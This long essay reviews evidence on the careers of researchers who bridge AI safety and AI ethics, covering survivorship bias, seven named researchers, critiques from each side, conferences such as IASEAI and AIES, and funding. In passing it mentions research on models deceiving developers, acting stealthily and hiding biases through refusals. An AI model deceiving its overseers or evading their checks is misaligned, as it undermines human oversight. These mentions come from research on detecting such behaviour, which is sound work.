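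Leahey and colleagues found that citations varied more among interdisciplinary scientists' papers, and concluded that these scientists have more flops as well as more hits. But a few big hits are enough to increase the variation, so the direct count of flops is better evidence.

A paper can succeed even if its author's career doesn't. Citations can come from readers in any field, but employers usually rely on advice from people in one department when deciding whether to keep the author. The author can also run out of time or money before the citations arrive.

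Studies that compare people's citations also include only those who stayed long enough to be compared. Suppose 100 researchers cross fields and 100 specialise. Ten years later, 40 of those who crossed are still publishing, with an average of 600 citations, and 70 of the specialists are, with an average of 500. Crossing looks better among those who stayed, but if those who left had no citations, the average for everyone who started is 240 for the researchers who crossed and 350 for the specialists. In a blog post on Leahey and colleagues' research, Greve makes the same point about stories of interdisciplinary triumphs, which leave out "all those who tried and didn't succeed".

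Survivorship can't explain the whole gain, though. Leahey and colleagues also compared papers by the same scientist, and the more interdisciplinary papers were still cited more. Weaker scientists leaving research can't explain a difference between two papers by one person who stayed. Survivorship does limit the advice one can draw from the result, because the gain was measured among people who stayed in research and may not be the same for those who left or for projects that nobody finished.

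### Is it mainly the young who lose?

Early-career researchers seem to be at greatest risk, but evidence is mixed on whether crossing fields harms them more at each step. Most exits in the biomedical data happened early, as people moved into faculty jobs and approached tenure decisions. Sun and colleagues suspect that researchers who combine fields are "late bloomers", but later success doesn't help someone get past the end of a two-year contract. Yet Leahey and colleagues found that older scientists lost slightly more output, and the penalty Hill and colleagues reported applies to people who already have a reputation.

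The most likely reconciliation is that the penalty can be similar at any age but have different consequences. Having two fewer papers may keep a postdoctoral researcher from getting a job, while a tenured professor would still have one. The same applies to grants, since a professor who loses one competition can usually wait for the next.

Scientists behave as if they know this. Among the biomedical researchers, those who began with very interdisciplinary work moved towards a single discipline in the first years after their doctorate, while those who began as specialists broadened. This looks sensible for a career, but Berkes and colleagues found a drawback for science: people who began as specialists gained slightly less from interdisciplinary papers than people who began by combining fields. The early departures also leave fewer supervisors to train others, and students of interdisciplinary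 supervisors tend to do more interdisciplinary work.

### How far the figures apply to AI

AI safety and AI ethics are much closer in subject than most of the fields in these studies. Both rely heavily on machine learning, and much of their work would probably fall under computer science in standard classifications. If the two had a similarity of 0.9 on Leahey and colleagues' scale, a paper that drew equally on both would score only 0.05. A student with a computer science degree who moved from fairness to alignment within the same department wouldn't count as changing subject in Xiang and colleagues' data.

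Learning the other field should therefore be easier than these studies suggest, at least for technical work. A philosopher who takes up interpretability, or an engineer who takes up the sociology of work, has more to learn and is closer to the cases the studies cover.

None of these studies measured hostility between fields. Chemists may find a physicist's paper confusing, but they seldom think that physics draws attention away from people who are suffering now. Leahey and colleagues' finding that reviewers were not the main obstacle might not hold in a field where some reviewers regard the other community's concerns as a distraction. Bromham and colleagues suggest that grant panels may lack the expertise to judge interdisciplinary proposals, but a panel drawn from AI safety or AI ethics could understand a joint proposal and still reject it because it disagrees with the proposal's priorities.

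The definition of leaving research also fits AI badly. Safety researchers publish much of their work on web forums, and a researcher who moves to a company or a regulator may gain influence while publishing nothing in journals. Berkes and colleagues would count that person's career as over after five years. There has also been little time to observe anyone. The first papers from FAccT and AIES appeared in 2018, so only the earliest have had the eight years that Uzzi and colleagues allowed for a paper to become a hit.

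## What careers have bridging researchers had?

The researchers best known for working on both AI safety and AI ethics have mostly had successful careers, usually at universities or at Google DeepMind. No public record suggests that anyone in the seven cases below lost a job because of this work. But people whose careers suffered would be much harder to find, so a list of well-known names is bound to look encouraging.

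### What different careers would show

If the two communities police the boundary between them, a researcher will lose standing for associating with the other community, even if their work is as good as anyone else's. For example, an ethics conference might stop inviting an organiser who has accepted a fellowship from a safety funder.

If the divide is only a matter of specialisation, researchers who cross it should lose some output and funding, about as much as those who move between other sciences, but they should not face hostility.

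If each community rewards only its own kind of work, people who combine the two should do best with employers outside both, perhaps philosophy departments, schools of public policy or government offices.

The predictions overlap because, if a policy school hired a bridging researcher, an outsider couldn't tell whether both communities distrusted that person or both liked them but had no job for them. Career records also can't show that two people's work was equally good, which is the hard part of showing that a community punishes people for their associations.

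A better test, which nobody seems to have tried, would borrow a method from studies of hiring discrimination. Researchers send employers invented applications that are identical except for one detail. Two applicants could have the same papers and grades, but one would list a fellowship from a funder linked to effective altruism and the other a government fellowship of the same size. If hiring committees on the ethics side rated the first applicant lower, the link to effective altruism would be the reason.

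### Seven people

This section covers people who have published on both AI safety and AI ethics, or held positions in institutions of both, and whose careers can be followed through public professional pages. The table dates each person's bridging work from early public evidence of it, though their interest may have begun earlier.

| Person | Training | Position when the bridging work began | Later position | Brokering on record |
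|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seth Lazar | Political theory | Head of a philosophy school when he took up AI in 2018, professor by 2023 | Professor at Johns Hopkins (2026) | Co-organised a workshop for both communities |
| Atoosa Kasirzadeh | Applied mathematics, then philosophy | Postdoctoral fellow (about 2021) | Assistant professor at Carnegie Mellon, also affiliated with DeepMind | None clear, but has held roles in both communities |
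| Deborah Raji | Robotics engineering, then computer science | Recent graduate with research fellowships (about 2020) | Researcher at Berkeley, with a civil rights fellowship | Took lessons from deployed systems to safety researchers |
| Laura Weidinger | Not given on her homepage | Researcher at DeepMind (by 2021) | Staff research scientist at DeepMind (2024) | None clear |
| Iason Gabriel | Political philosophy | Researcher at DeepMind (by 2021) | Leads a research team at DeepMind | None clear |
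| Jess Whittlestone | Mathematics and philosophy, then behavioural science | Researcher at Cambridge (by 2020) | Head of AI policy at a think tank (by 2023) | Encouraged officials to consult ethics experts |
| Stephen Casper | Computer science | Doctoral student at MIT (by 2024) | Assistant professor at Harvard (2026) | None clear |

Casper fits the rule least well. His early affiliations were nearly all on the safety side, and he qualifies mainly because he published a paper at FAccT in 2024 on how much access to an AI system outside auditors need.

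Alondra Nelson also counts as a bridging researcher because of the *Science* article she wrote with Lazar. She had already been acting head of the White House science office when she wrote it, so her career is not evidence of how bridging affects researchers who are not yet established.

### Seniority and standing

Lazar is the clearest example of someone who was established in philosophy before moving into AI. His *Curriculum Vitae* lists a book and 21 articles by the end of 2017, mostly on the ethics of war and self-defence, and none on AI. He was head of the philosophy school at the Australian National University when he began leading the university's project on machine intelligence in 2018.

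Lazar then gained standing in AI ethics. According to the Knight First Amendment Institute's profile *Seth Lazar*, he was programme co-chair of AIES in 2021 and general co-chair of FAccT in 2022. The article on AI safety came a year later, when he was very unlikely to lose his job over a cold reception from safety researchers.

The other six had less protection. Whittlestone recalls in the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk's *Meet the Researcher* that she entered the field through a postdoctoral position in AI policy at Cambridge in early 2018. Casper was still a doctoral student in February 2026 and became an assistant professor later that year. Their careers show that junior researchers can do bridging work.

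Academic rank can be a poor guide to standing, however. Raji began her doctorate in 2021, so she was the most junior of the seven by rank when she worked on the critique of *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*. But her CV lists 2020 awards from the Electronic Frontier Foundation, which campaigns for civil liberties online, and from *MIT Technology Review*. She had also worked with the Algorithmic Justice League, which exposes bias in AI products, and with Google's Ethical AI team, according to the Knight First Amendment Institute's profile *Inioluwa Deborah Raji*.

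Several of the others had help from established researchers. Kasirzadeh wrote in an early profile, *Atoosa Kasirzadeh*, that she was a postdoctoral fellow on the Australian project, which Lazar led, while finishing a second doctorate. According to SCAI's *Stephen Casper* (2025), Dylan Hadfield-Menell, who spoke at Lazar's Stanford workshop, supervised Casper at MIT. These cases fit the prediction that newcomers do better with a sponsor, but they don't confirm it, since sponsors choose whom to help.

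### A small and connected group

The careers of these seven people overlap too much to count as independent tests of how the communities treat brokers. Gabriel has been an affiliate of Lazar's laboratory, according to MINT Lab's profile *Iason Gabriel*, and he and Lazar co-wrote, with others, a paper on alignment for a 2026 conference. Weidinger, Kasirzadeh and Gabriel all worked on a list of the risks of language models, which appeared at FAccT in 2022, when Lazar was general co-chair.

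Weidinger's co-authors on that list include Geoffrey Irving, who works on technical safety, and Abeba Birhane, a prominent researcher on the ethics side, according to Weidinger's *Selected Research*. Ties between researchers are usually measured by counting joint papers. By that measure, this one publication connected everyone who wrote it to both communities, though Irving and Birhane may never have discussed it with each other.

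These careers may overlap because a few welcoming people made bridging easier for everyone around them. If so, a researcher without those contacts might have found it much harder. Or they may overlap because so few people are interested in both agendas that they were bound to meet. Either way, success in one of these careers made success in some of the others more likely.

### Where they found work

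Google is the most common link, shared by five of the seven researchers, although their involvement varied enormously. Gabriel and Weidinger have both worked at DeepMind for years, and Raji worked with Google's Ethical AI team. Kasirzadeh has been a visiting researcher at Google Research, and the 2026 study by Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh lists DeepMind as one of her affiliations. Lazar was a visiting researcher at Google in 2025 for one day a week over six months, or about 26 working days.

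The other two, Whittlestone and Casper, have emphasized their distance from industry. TIME reported in 2023 that Whittlestone was aware of how many people in AI safety worked for companies, and hoped to take extreme risks seriously without that conflict of interest. Casper's Harvard Kennedy School faculty page states that he "never has and never will work for big tech". The seven researchers differ more visibly in their attitudes to working for technology companies than in their attitudes to safety and ethics.

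Few of them have worked mainly for an organisation that belongs to one community. Whittlestone is the clearest exception, having joined the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank that concentrates on extreme risks. Raji has a fellowship at the Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights, according to her homepage, *Inioluwa Deborah Raji*, but she is also a researcher at Berkeley. Lazar and Casper both joined schools of government or public policy in 2026. None of the seven seems to have become known for ethics and then moved to a safety non-profit such as Redwood Research, or to have moved from a safety organisation to DAIR.

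This is roughly what we would expect if each community had its own separate rewards. But most AI ethics researchers work at universities anyway, and many safety researchers work at large companies, so a group chosen at random from the two communities might have a similar mix of employers. The pattern would be stronger evidence of separate rewards if specialists of the same age and training often found jobs in their own community's organisations and bridging researchers seldom did.

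A background in philosophy may help bridging researchers because a philosopher who writes about alignment can still publish in philosophy journals and impress a philosophy department, whatever either AI community thinks. Lazar, Gabriel and Kasirzadeh all have doctorates in philosophy or political theory, and Whittlestone studied philosophy as an undergraduate. Lazar's CV lists two papers that he presented at FAccT on a "non-archival" basis, which meant that the conference didn't formally publish them. Both then went to philosophy journals, so he reached an audience at FAccT and still got credit in philosophy.

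Most of the seven also have a named speciality. Raji works on algorithmic auditing, Casper on technical AI governance and Whittlestone on AI policy. Having a named speciality could help them avoid the problem Zuckerman found with companies that fit no analyst's category. A committee that wants an expert on audits can compare Raji with other auditors without deciding whether she belongs to safety or ethics.

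### Evidence against strict policing

Some of these careers suggest that ties to one community don't always exclude a researcher from the other. Kasirzadeh has been on the steering committee of FAccT, the ethics side's main conference, while also being a research affiliate of the Centre for the Governance of AI, according to the Knight First Amendment Institute's profile *Atoosa Kasirzadeh*. The centre began at Bostrom's institute in Oxford, and many of its people are concerned with catastrophic risk.

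Whittlestone started on the safety side. Before her doctorate she helped develop the coaching at 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation with roots in effective altruism, according to *Jess Whittlestone*, a profile on the movement's website. She and Carina Prunkl later argued that "near-term" and "long-term" were unhelpful labels, but she still went on to a senior job on the safety side, as head of AI policy at an organisation devoted to extreme risks.

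These cases rule out only the strictest kind of policing. A community might welcome a few bridging researchers with excellent records and still treat others unfairly. It might also accept a philosopher who writes about shared values but not an engineer who publicly attacks its funders. Committee posts are usually unpaid, so offering one shows less trust than offering a permanent job.

### Who acted as a broker

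Lazar has the strongest record of brokering. He acted as a *tertius iungens*, a broker who brings others together, when he co-organised the Stanford workshop. The Stanford McCoy Family Center for Ethics in Society said the workshop placed safety researchers "in conversation" with people who work on fairness and accountability.

Whittlestone did something similar for government. Before Britain's AI safety summit in 2023, she encouraged officials to involve AI ethics experts, according to TIME. She also told the magazine that, although she had mostly worked on extreme risks, she was "almost worrying" that they were getting too much attention, and that inequality, disinformation and the concentration of power were getting too little. She came from the safety side and used her access to officials to argue for the other side's concerns. This does not show whether officials invited anyone on her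 advice.

Raji's critique of *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* fits the role of representative because it brought the ethics side's knowledge of real failures to safety researchers. For the other four, the public record mainly establishes the positions they held and the papers they wrote. Gabriel's team at DeepMind is called Humanity, Ethics and Alignment, according to the Oxford Institute for Ethics in AI's *Oxford Philosophy, Law, and Politics Colloquium*, but the name alone doesn't establish that he is a go-between.

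### The International AI Safety Report

The International AI Safety Report better shows what bridging researchers might achieve. It surveys the evidence on advanced AI. A large international group led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio wrote it for governments. The first full edition appeared in January 2025 and the second in February 2026.

People from both communities worked on the International AI Safety Report, which is intended for governments around the world. Casper and Raji were both in the writing group for the 2025 edition. Nelson was a senior adviser, as were Stuart Russell and Geoffrey Hinton, two of the best-known people on the safety side. Prunkl, Whittlestone's co-author, was one of the two lead writers of the 2026 edition. CSIS's *Inside The Second International AI Safety Report* (2026) credits the section on technical safeguards to Casper, a doctoral student.

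The 2025 edition devoted considerable space to the ethics agenda. It treated bias and loss of control as two kinds of malfunction, and had separate sections on privacy, copyright and environmental damage. A minister looking up biological weapons would also see discrimination in the table of contents. But the report placed these dangers side by side more than it connected them. Each had its own section, so a reader could study one without learning how it affected another.

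The 2026 edition focused more narrowly on risks emerging from the most capable systems and no longer had separate sections on bias, privacy or the environment. A researcher known for connecting the safety and ethics agendas became a lead writer of this edition, which gave the ethics agenda less space.

Prunkl may still have influenced the text. Lead writers work within a scope that other people help to set, and without her the text might have included even less about harm to society. But the change shows that the names on a document are a poor guide to its contents. Measuring a writer's influence would require comparing drafts from before and after the person joined, then finding out whether any government acted on the passages that changed. The drafts of this text aren't public.

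The author list is also too long to show who worked with whom. According to CSIS, more than 100 experts contributed to the second edition, and dblp, an index of computer science publications, lists dozens of people for the first. A list of 100 names contains 4,950 pairs of people, and many of those pairs may never have spoken to each other.

### Access to governments and companies

Bridging researchers also have access to decision-makers. Whittlestone spent much of her time advising British officials, and Casper did a research residency at the UK AI Security Institute, the government body that tests advanced models. But access doesn't always bring influence. Whittlestone wanted the 2023 summit to go beyond voluntary promises from companies, and it ended with a declaration and an agreement on testing, neither of them legally binding. One adviser could hardly have decided the outcome of an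 international summit, so the result is little evidence of her skill either way, but it is a reason not to treat an advisory role as an achievement in itself.

Inside companies, the best evidence of influence is involvement in the products. Weidinger lists contributions to several of DeepMind's models, including Gemini, its main family of language models. This suggests that her work reached the people who build the models. Stronger evidence would be a release that DeepMind delayed or a feature it changed because of an evaluation she designed.

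Companies can also publish work from both agendas without combining them. The DeepMind Institute, where the company publishes essays about very advanced AI, has one by the safety researchers Rohin Shah and Anca Dragan on reading a model's reasoning for signs of deception. It has another by Stephen Cave, one of the earlier advocates of reconciling the two sides, on what kind of society people should want. Shah, Dragan and Cave didn't need to agree on anything, or even read each other's work, for the site to publish both essays.

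### People who left

Nobody in the table left a job in public protest, but others have. The most detailed recent account is *Why I Left Google DeepMind* (July 2026) by Alex Turner, an alignment researcher who once worked at Russell's centre in Berkeley. Turner describes a campaign against the company's work for American immigration enforcement and the military. Turner was thus a safety specialist taking up surveillance and state violence, which are longstanding concerns in AI ethics.

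Turner's colleagues don't seem to have objected. A message asking Google to hold firm received more than 125 approving reactions, and a petition gathered about 250 signatures within a day or two. Google signed a military contract anyway. Turner thought its terms didn't rule out autonomous weapons or mass surveillance, and resigned. Turner was unemployed when the essay appeared, having turned down an approach from OpenAI's safety team.

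Turner's dispute was with an employer over a contract, and the safety community didn't force Turner out. Timnit Gebru's exit from Google in December 2020, the best-known departure on the ethics side, also followed a dispute with an employer, in her case about a paper on the dangers of large language models. Both cases show that researchers can suffer for opposing a company, but not that one research community punished someone for working with the other.

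Turner also describes an attempt to get help from the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI, which was set up to speak for both concerns. At its conference in Paris in February 2026, Turner asked what other companies should do about the American government's pressure on Anthropic to accept military uses that the company had ruled out. Russell, who chairs the association's steering committee, replied that it would probably poll its members on whether to take a position. By Turner's account, the poll never happened and the association made no statement. The association's interim director gave Turner several reasons, including lack of time.

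The essay gives one side of the story, and Turner acknowledges that readers can't check its reports of private conversations. If the account is accurate, an organisation can bring both communities into one building and still be unable or unwilling to act for them on an urgent question.

DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, has defended having a seat at the table when safety decisions are made. Turner replies in the essay that people with ethical commitments had such seats, and the contract still contained no binding concession to them. The argument is strong about the contract itself, but it doesn't show what the company would have signed if those people had left earlier. Turner also accepts that Hassabis's presence may have prevented something worse.

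First-person accounts by junior researchers are harder to find, and none seems to describe losing a job, a supervisor or an invitation because of work bridging the two fields. The closest are the anonymous interviews by Bo and colleagues, but those researchers complained that contact between the communities was superficial, not that they were punished for seeking it.

Such accounts might be missing even if the experience were common. Hiring committees rarely explain their rejections, so unsuccessful applicants may never know whether they were rejected because of an association, a weak paper or a stronger rival. When a contract isn't renewed, there is no public record of it. People who still want a job in the field have a reason to keep quiet, and some former employees have signed agreements not to criticise the companies they worked for. Casper says on his page that he has never signed one.

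### Why visible careers look too good

Successful researchers are usually easier to study, because universities write profiles of their professors and conferences print biographies of their speakers. Nobody maintains a page about a student who wrote one paper on fairness and alignment, couldn't find a supervisor and left to work at a bank. Three of the seven people in the table have appeared in TIME's coverage of leading figures in AI, a much higher share than a random sample of bridging researchers would likely have.

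The list above could easily contain no failures even if half of all bridging researchers failed to build a career. Suppose those who succeeded were nine times as likely to have a detailed public profile. Then 90% of the people with profiles would have succeeded, and a sample of seven of them would include no failures about 48% of the time (0.9^7).

Seven cases would be too few even without this bias. If the true failure rate were 35%, a random sample of seven would contain no failures about 5% of the time. The number of people in the table is also only 0.3% of the number of mixed authors in Roytburg and Miller's network (2,328), and nobody has followed most of those authors' careers.

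The selection rule is also biased towards people who bridged the communities for long enough to leave a record in both. It would miss anyone who tried bridging briefly and returned to a single field, even if that person is now a successful specialist. Some of those people might have been discouraged and others might have found the second field uninteresting, but a list of publications wouldn't show which.

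These researchers' success also doesn't show that bridging helped them. Lazar might have become a professor at Johns Hopkins by writing only about war, and Casper might have been hired for his technical research alone. AI became far more important to governments and universities during these careers, so specialists in either community had more opportunities too. Testing whether bridging helped would require comparing bridging researchers with similar specialists over the same years, which a list of only bridging researchers doesn't allow.

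A fairer study would start with everyone who published a paper combining the two agendas in, for example, 2020 or 2021, including those with no later work. It would match each person with a specialist who had a similar number of papers and collaborators at the time, and find out what both were doing five years later. It would count jobs at companies, regulators and charities as well as academic posts. Most importantly, it would interview the people who left, since only they can explain whether they lost interest, found something better or felt that neither community wanted them.

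## How has each side received bridging work?

Bridging work has drawn some sharp criticism, but most of it targets the idea of uniting the two communities, not particular papers. Conferences have been fairly open to researchers who do bridging work. Funding is harder to judge because the best-known claim, that neither side's funders will pay for such work, is based on how funders word their priorities.

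### The ethics side: who sets the terms?

Brian Chen, policy director of the research institute Data & Society, argued against a shared label for the two fields in *The Siren Song of “AI Safety”* (Chen, 2023), a November 2023 response to a speech by Kamala Harris, then vice president of the United States. Harris had defined AI risk to include threats to humanity as a whole as well as threats to individuals and communities, a definition that many bridging researchers would accept. Chen objected that the word "safety" favours certain remedies. He argued that people who think of a harm as a safety problem look for audits, standards and reporting rules, and are less likely to ask whether a company should be collecting the data or monitoring its workers at all.

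Chen supports this with the political scientist Naomi Murakawa's history of American policing. The Truman administration wanted to protect Black Americans from white mobs, and defined their right to safety as freedom from "lawless violence". Murakawa argues that this made state violence look legitimate as long as officials followed procedure. Reformers then worked on modernising the police, and the prisons grew. Chen fears that campaigners against harmful AI could end up similarly able to demand a better audit of a system but not its removal.

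One historical case can show that a shared label may narrow a debate, but not that it usually does. Chen was also writing about politicians, who need a phrase that holds a coalition together, whereas researchers can propose whatever remedy they like. Kapoor and colleagues, for example, want to take control of AI agents away from large platforms, which goes much further than an audit. The criticism fits evaluation frameworks better, especially when a company's own staff design them. Chen's employer, Data & Society, doesn't reject bridging work altogether, since its reading list recommends a sociotechnical approach to AI safety.

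The linguist Emily Bender rejected the premise that AI safety and AI ethics have a rift to heal. In a July 2023 essay, which OODA Loop reposted in part, Bender recalled telling two journalists that talk of a "schism" was ahistorical. Bender described one side as making noise about "fantasies" of all-powerful AI and the other as addressing actual harm. Someone who holds this view will hear a call for unity as a request to treat an imaginary danger as equal to a real one. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh's focus on shared research problems partly avoids Bender's objection, because it doesn't depend on the two sides having a common history.

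According to bradleclerc, some ethics researchers, including Gebru, think that safety tests let AI companies claim to be safe while present harm continues. To these researchers, advice to build more technical tools can sound like a demand that ethics research resemble safety research before anyone takes it seriously. In response, bradleclerc argues that ethics researchers should have their own technical tools so that they can choose their own questions and publish without permission from laboratories they distrust.

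That would make ethics researchers less dependent on safety researchers, but it wouldn't necessarily connect the two groups. A team could use its own interpretability tools for years without speaking to a safety researcher. The team would also need access to a model's internals, which companies control unless they release the model's weights.

### The safety side: what gets diluted?

Safety researchers' main objection is that a broad agenda could crowd out work on catastrophe. This objection came up in 2023, when a writer on a web forum for effective altruists proposed a political coalition of the two communities. The writer argued that every harm people fear from AI, from discrimination to extinction, comes from a few powerful, unaccountable companies, so both communities should work to restrain them. The proposal went further than most earlier ones, which had asked for cooperation on research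 or particular policies.

One commenter replied that both communities might agree that testing AI systems is important but still disagree strongly about which tests to run. The commenter warned that when groups with different priorities join forces, one or both may weaken their goals. Members may also start to censor themselves. For example, a safety researcher who thinks a model might deceive its developers could avoid saying so because allies in AI ethics would find it strange.

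Defenders of the proposal answered that a coalition would add to existing work, so each community could keep running the tests it valued. They also pointed out that outsiders bring knowledge a group lacks, which might make up for some loss of frankness. The first answer works when there are enough people and money for both agendas, but it is less convincing when somebody has to divide a fixed budget.

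If a law required AI companies to spend a tenth of their research budget on "safety", a company using a broad definition could comply by making its chatbot more polite, which customers want anyway, and spend nothing on preventing loss of control. This problem seems to me too serious to leave to goodwill, but lawmakers could solve it while keeping the broad definition by setting separate requirements for each kind of harm.

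Another commenter questioned whether the two communities should want the same policies. Suppose AI brings benefits worth 100 and causes present harm worth 20. Someone who counts only these will want to reduce the harm and keep the technology. If there is also a 1% chance of a catastrophe that causes harm worth 50,000, the expected harm rises to 520, and the same person should want to stop the technology. The beliefs that divide the communities therefore affect what they should ask governments to do.

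The proposal's author replied that it was for people who already think the current path is too dangerous, whatever their reasons. That answer is consistent, but it makes the coalition smaller, since it would exclude an ethics researcher who wants better rules for software used in hiring but doesn't want to slow AI down.

### Which side is more hostile?

In other online discussions that year, several effective altruists said that they had often seen ethics researchers attack the safety community but rarely the reverse. One admitted that this impression surely came from a biased sample. Others thought the safety side was also at fault. One thought that posts by safety researchers usually treated fairness research as somewhere between useless and slightly helpful, and another said that the most committed safety people would never see work on bias as more than a trivial distraction. A third attributed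 ethics researchers' anger to the safety community's closeness to the companies that build large models.

If these impressions are right, the ethics side is more publicly hostile, while the safety side expresses its hostility as indifference. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh's counts of confrontational papers also support this. But the comments are very weak evidence, because they come from people who chose to join a discussion on one side's forum, and much of what they describe is social media, where the angriest people post the most. One participant said there was no evidence that most people who attend FAccT are hostile.

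The comments about Lazar show how unreliable such impressions can be. One person considered him impossible to win over, another suspected he was competing with effective altruists for money and attention, and a third said his online exchanges with Whittlestone had been productive. Lazar co-wrote the best-known proposal for sociotechnical safety research, so the first two are examples of safety-minded people treating a bridging researcher as an opponent. The comments contain no evidence that he lost an invitation or a grant as a result.

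Participants also mentioned collaborations that had gone well, including papers by Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh and a project on the global politics of AI by Haydn Belfield, from the existential-risk side, and Kerry McInerney, from the ethics side.

### A conference with both words in its name

Bridging researchers need somewhere to publish where reviewers won't treat half of their work as irrelevant. The most obvious place is the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI (IASEAI), which held its first conference in Paris on 6 and 7 February 2025. According to Civic Tech Guide's *Conference of the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI (IASEAI)*, attendance was free but by invitation, and people had to submit a statement of interest or an abstract.

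The speakers came from both communities. ICT4Peace, which took part, lists Hinton, Bengio, Russell, Dragan and Max Tegmark, who spoke about limits to prevent AI from becoming an existential threat. It also lists Margaret Mitchell, chief ethics scientist at the AI platform Hugging Face, and Kate Crawford, who spoke about AI and sustainability. The advance notice in the OECD's *Artificial intelligence update and media planner* (2025) gave top billing to Hinton, the journalist Maria Ressa, the economist Joseph Stiglitz and the OECD's secretary-general. The organisers evidently wanted an audience beyond the two communities.

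The topics were less balanced than the speakers. ICT4Peace lists tracks on global coordination, safety engineering, manipulation, alignment, interpretability and controlling real systems. Both communities study manipulation and interpretability, but no track title mentions discrimination, labour or civil rights. An ethics researcher could reasonably conclude from this list that the safety side had chosen the topics.

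Some sessions did combine the two sets of concerns. The Schwartz Reisman Institute's *The path to safe, ethical AI* describes a meeting with more than 40 talks, where Kasirzadeh moderated a panel that included Toby Ord, a philosopher known for work on existential risk, and the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield. The panel discussed existential risk and who decides when AI is "safe enough", a question about power as much as engineering.

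Evi Micha gave a more technical example. Developers often train AI models on people's comparisons between pairs of answers, using a standard statistical model to turn the comparisons into a single score. Micha treated this as a problem in social choice theory, the study of how to combine many people's preferences into one decision. The statistical model violates some of that theory's basic principles, and Micha proposed rules that do better. The work connects a training method central to alignment with an old concern in ethics, fairness between people with different preferences.

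The second conference, in February 2026, brought more than 800 researchers from 65 countries to UNESCO's headquarters in Paris, according to Forbes' *As Davos & India Celebrated AI, Paris Sounded The Alarm*. One session covered human values and social norms. Rutgers AI Ethics Lab's *Safety & Ethics Presentation at UNESCO, Paris* describes presentations there on an index of AI and human rights and another on AI and democratic values. AIMII, a workshop, covered manipulation and the integrity of information, which both communities care about.

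IASEAI published 58 papers from the conference in July 2026. They include a proposed international agreement to prevent the premature creation of superintelligence, and tests by Google DeepMind researchers of whether models can act stealthily. The same volume has papers on fairness in recommender systems, on whether AI companies' environmental policies match their actual impact, and on predicting foot complications in diabetic patients in Ontario. Roytburg and Miller, whose study of the divide is also in the volume, describe the association's community as "explicitly positioned at the intersection" of safety, ethics and alignment.

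Most of these papers clearly belong to one agenda or the other, so the volume resembles what Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh call compartmentalised coexistence. People can present in neighbouring rooms and learn nothing from each other, and some of Bo and colleagues' interviewees complained of roughly this. A better test of the conference would be whether people who met there later wrote papers together or cited each other's work.

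For an individual researcher, however, a formal publication has some value even if nobody in the next room reads it. AAAI Press publishes the proceedings and registers a permanent identifier for each paper, which makes the work easy to find and cite. But the conference has met only twice, so a hiring committee may not know how selective it is and may give more credit for a paper at FAccT or a large machine learning conference.

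### How open are the older venues?

The ethics side's conferences now at least accept safety topics. The call for papers from AIES (2026) invites work on fairness and bias, but also on "control, alignment, and scalable oversight", three standard subjects of safety research. AIES's *Poster sessions* for 2025 included a paper on analysing incidents that involve AI agents. Alan Chan, who has worked on the safety side at the Centre for the Governance of AI, co-wrote it.

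The keynotes are a better guide to what a conference's organizers think its members have in common. *What's on the programme at #AIES2026?* (Smith, 2026) lists four for the October meeting in Malmö. Their topics were threats to human rights, AI in the Nordic public sector, the limits of responsible AI, and lessons for AI ethics from 25 years of research on computer security. The last brought in knowledge from another field, but its title doesn't mention alignment or catastrophe. Safety researchers can submit papers to AIES, but they have less reason to expect its keynotes to address their main concerns.

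AIES (2025) sent a record 748 papers to reviewers and accepted a record 238, or 32%. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh found 21 bridging papers at FAccT and AIES, so reviewers sometimes accept such work, but without knowing how many bridging papers were rejected, nobody can tell whether their acceptance rate is higher or lower than 32%.

Technical conferences have also accepted bridging work. The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) had a separate alignment track at its January 2026 conference. AAAI's *AIA track oral talks 1* (2025) lists a talk on biases that language models have learned to hide by refusing to answer and, in the same session, one on how well models match opinion around the world. A researcher who uses safety methods to study discrimination could therefore present to an alignment audience without having to call the work ethics.

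The two sides also meet at SoLaR, a workshop on socially responsible language modelling at NeurIPS. The schedule in its *List of accepted papers* puts Bengio and Mitchell on the same panel and includes talks on making models robust, designing AI for different cultures and running trials of its effects on society. Workshops like this are cheap to organise and useful for meeting people, though a workshop paper usually counts for less than a conference paper in job applications.

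### Does the money fall between two stools?

bradleclerc argues that practically nobody funds work between the two communities. The essay's example is a researcher who wants to use interpretability to find out how language models encode racial bias. Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, published a call for safety research in 2025 with 21 research directions, and the essay says that a proposal about racial bias and justice doesn't match its language. Humanity AI, a coalition of ten foundations, promised $500 million over five years in October 2025. Its areas are democracy, education, humanities and culture, labour and the economy, and security, none of which mentions interpretability. Applicants would therefore have to hide half of the project from whichever funder they approached.

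The essay also suggests that funding keeps the quarrel going. Ethics researchers who argue that talk of extinction is a distraction also give foundations a reason to fund ethics, and safety researchers who call ethics vague advertise the technical rigour that their own funders like. The researchers can all be sincere, because funders will reward people who already hold the convenient view.

A 2024 paper by Ren and colleagues found that many safety benchmarks actually measure how capable a model is. According to the essay, ethics researchers used the finding to dismiss safety research, while safety researchers used it to ask for better benchmarks. The example shows how each side could use the same result to support its existing views, but the essay paraphrases both reactions without naming anyone who had them.

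The claim about funding is plausible, since a programme officer who has spent years on community projects may struggle to judge a paper on neural networks. But the wording of a funder's priorities is a poor guide to what it will fund. Humanity AI's five areas don't include "fairness audits" either, yet according to the essay, the MacArthur Foundation, which co-chairs the coalition, readily understands their value. A study of racial bias in hiring software could fit under labour, and a new interpretability method could appeal to a safety funder whatever concept the researcher tests it on.

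The essay concedes that researchers can win a grant from one side by playing down the other half of the project. This suggests that the money exists but is awkward to apply for. That still does harm, because a researcher who hides a project's ethical purpose can't easily ask the same funder to pay for a sociologist.

The essay also compares the funders' sizes misleadingly. It puts Humanity AI's $500 million at about four times what Open Philanthropy spends on AI safety in a year, but the $500 million covers five years. Spent evenly, that is $100 million a year, which is less than the essay's forecast of at least $130 million for Open Philanthropy's AI safety spending in 2025.

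Money also comes from sources other than these two funders. Governments have begun to invest in AI safety, as Britain did with its 2023 taskforce, and universities pay many bridging researchers' salaries. Anthropic and Google DeepMind used their own staff for their experiments with rules written by the public. Schmidt Sciences, a philanthropic organisation, supports Kasirzadeh through its AI2050 fellowships. In 2024 Britain's AI Safety Institute, since renamed the AI Security Institute, invited proposals on "systemic" safety, which concerns AI's effects on the institutions and services around it.

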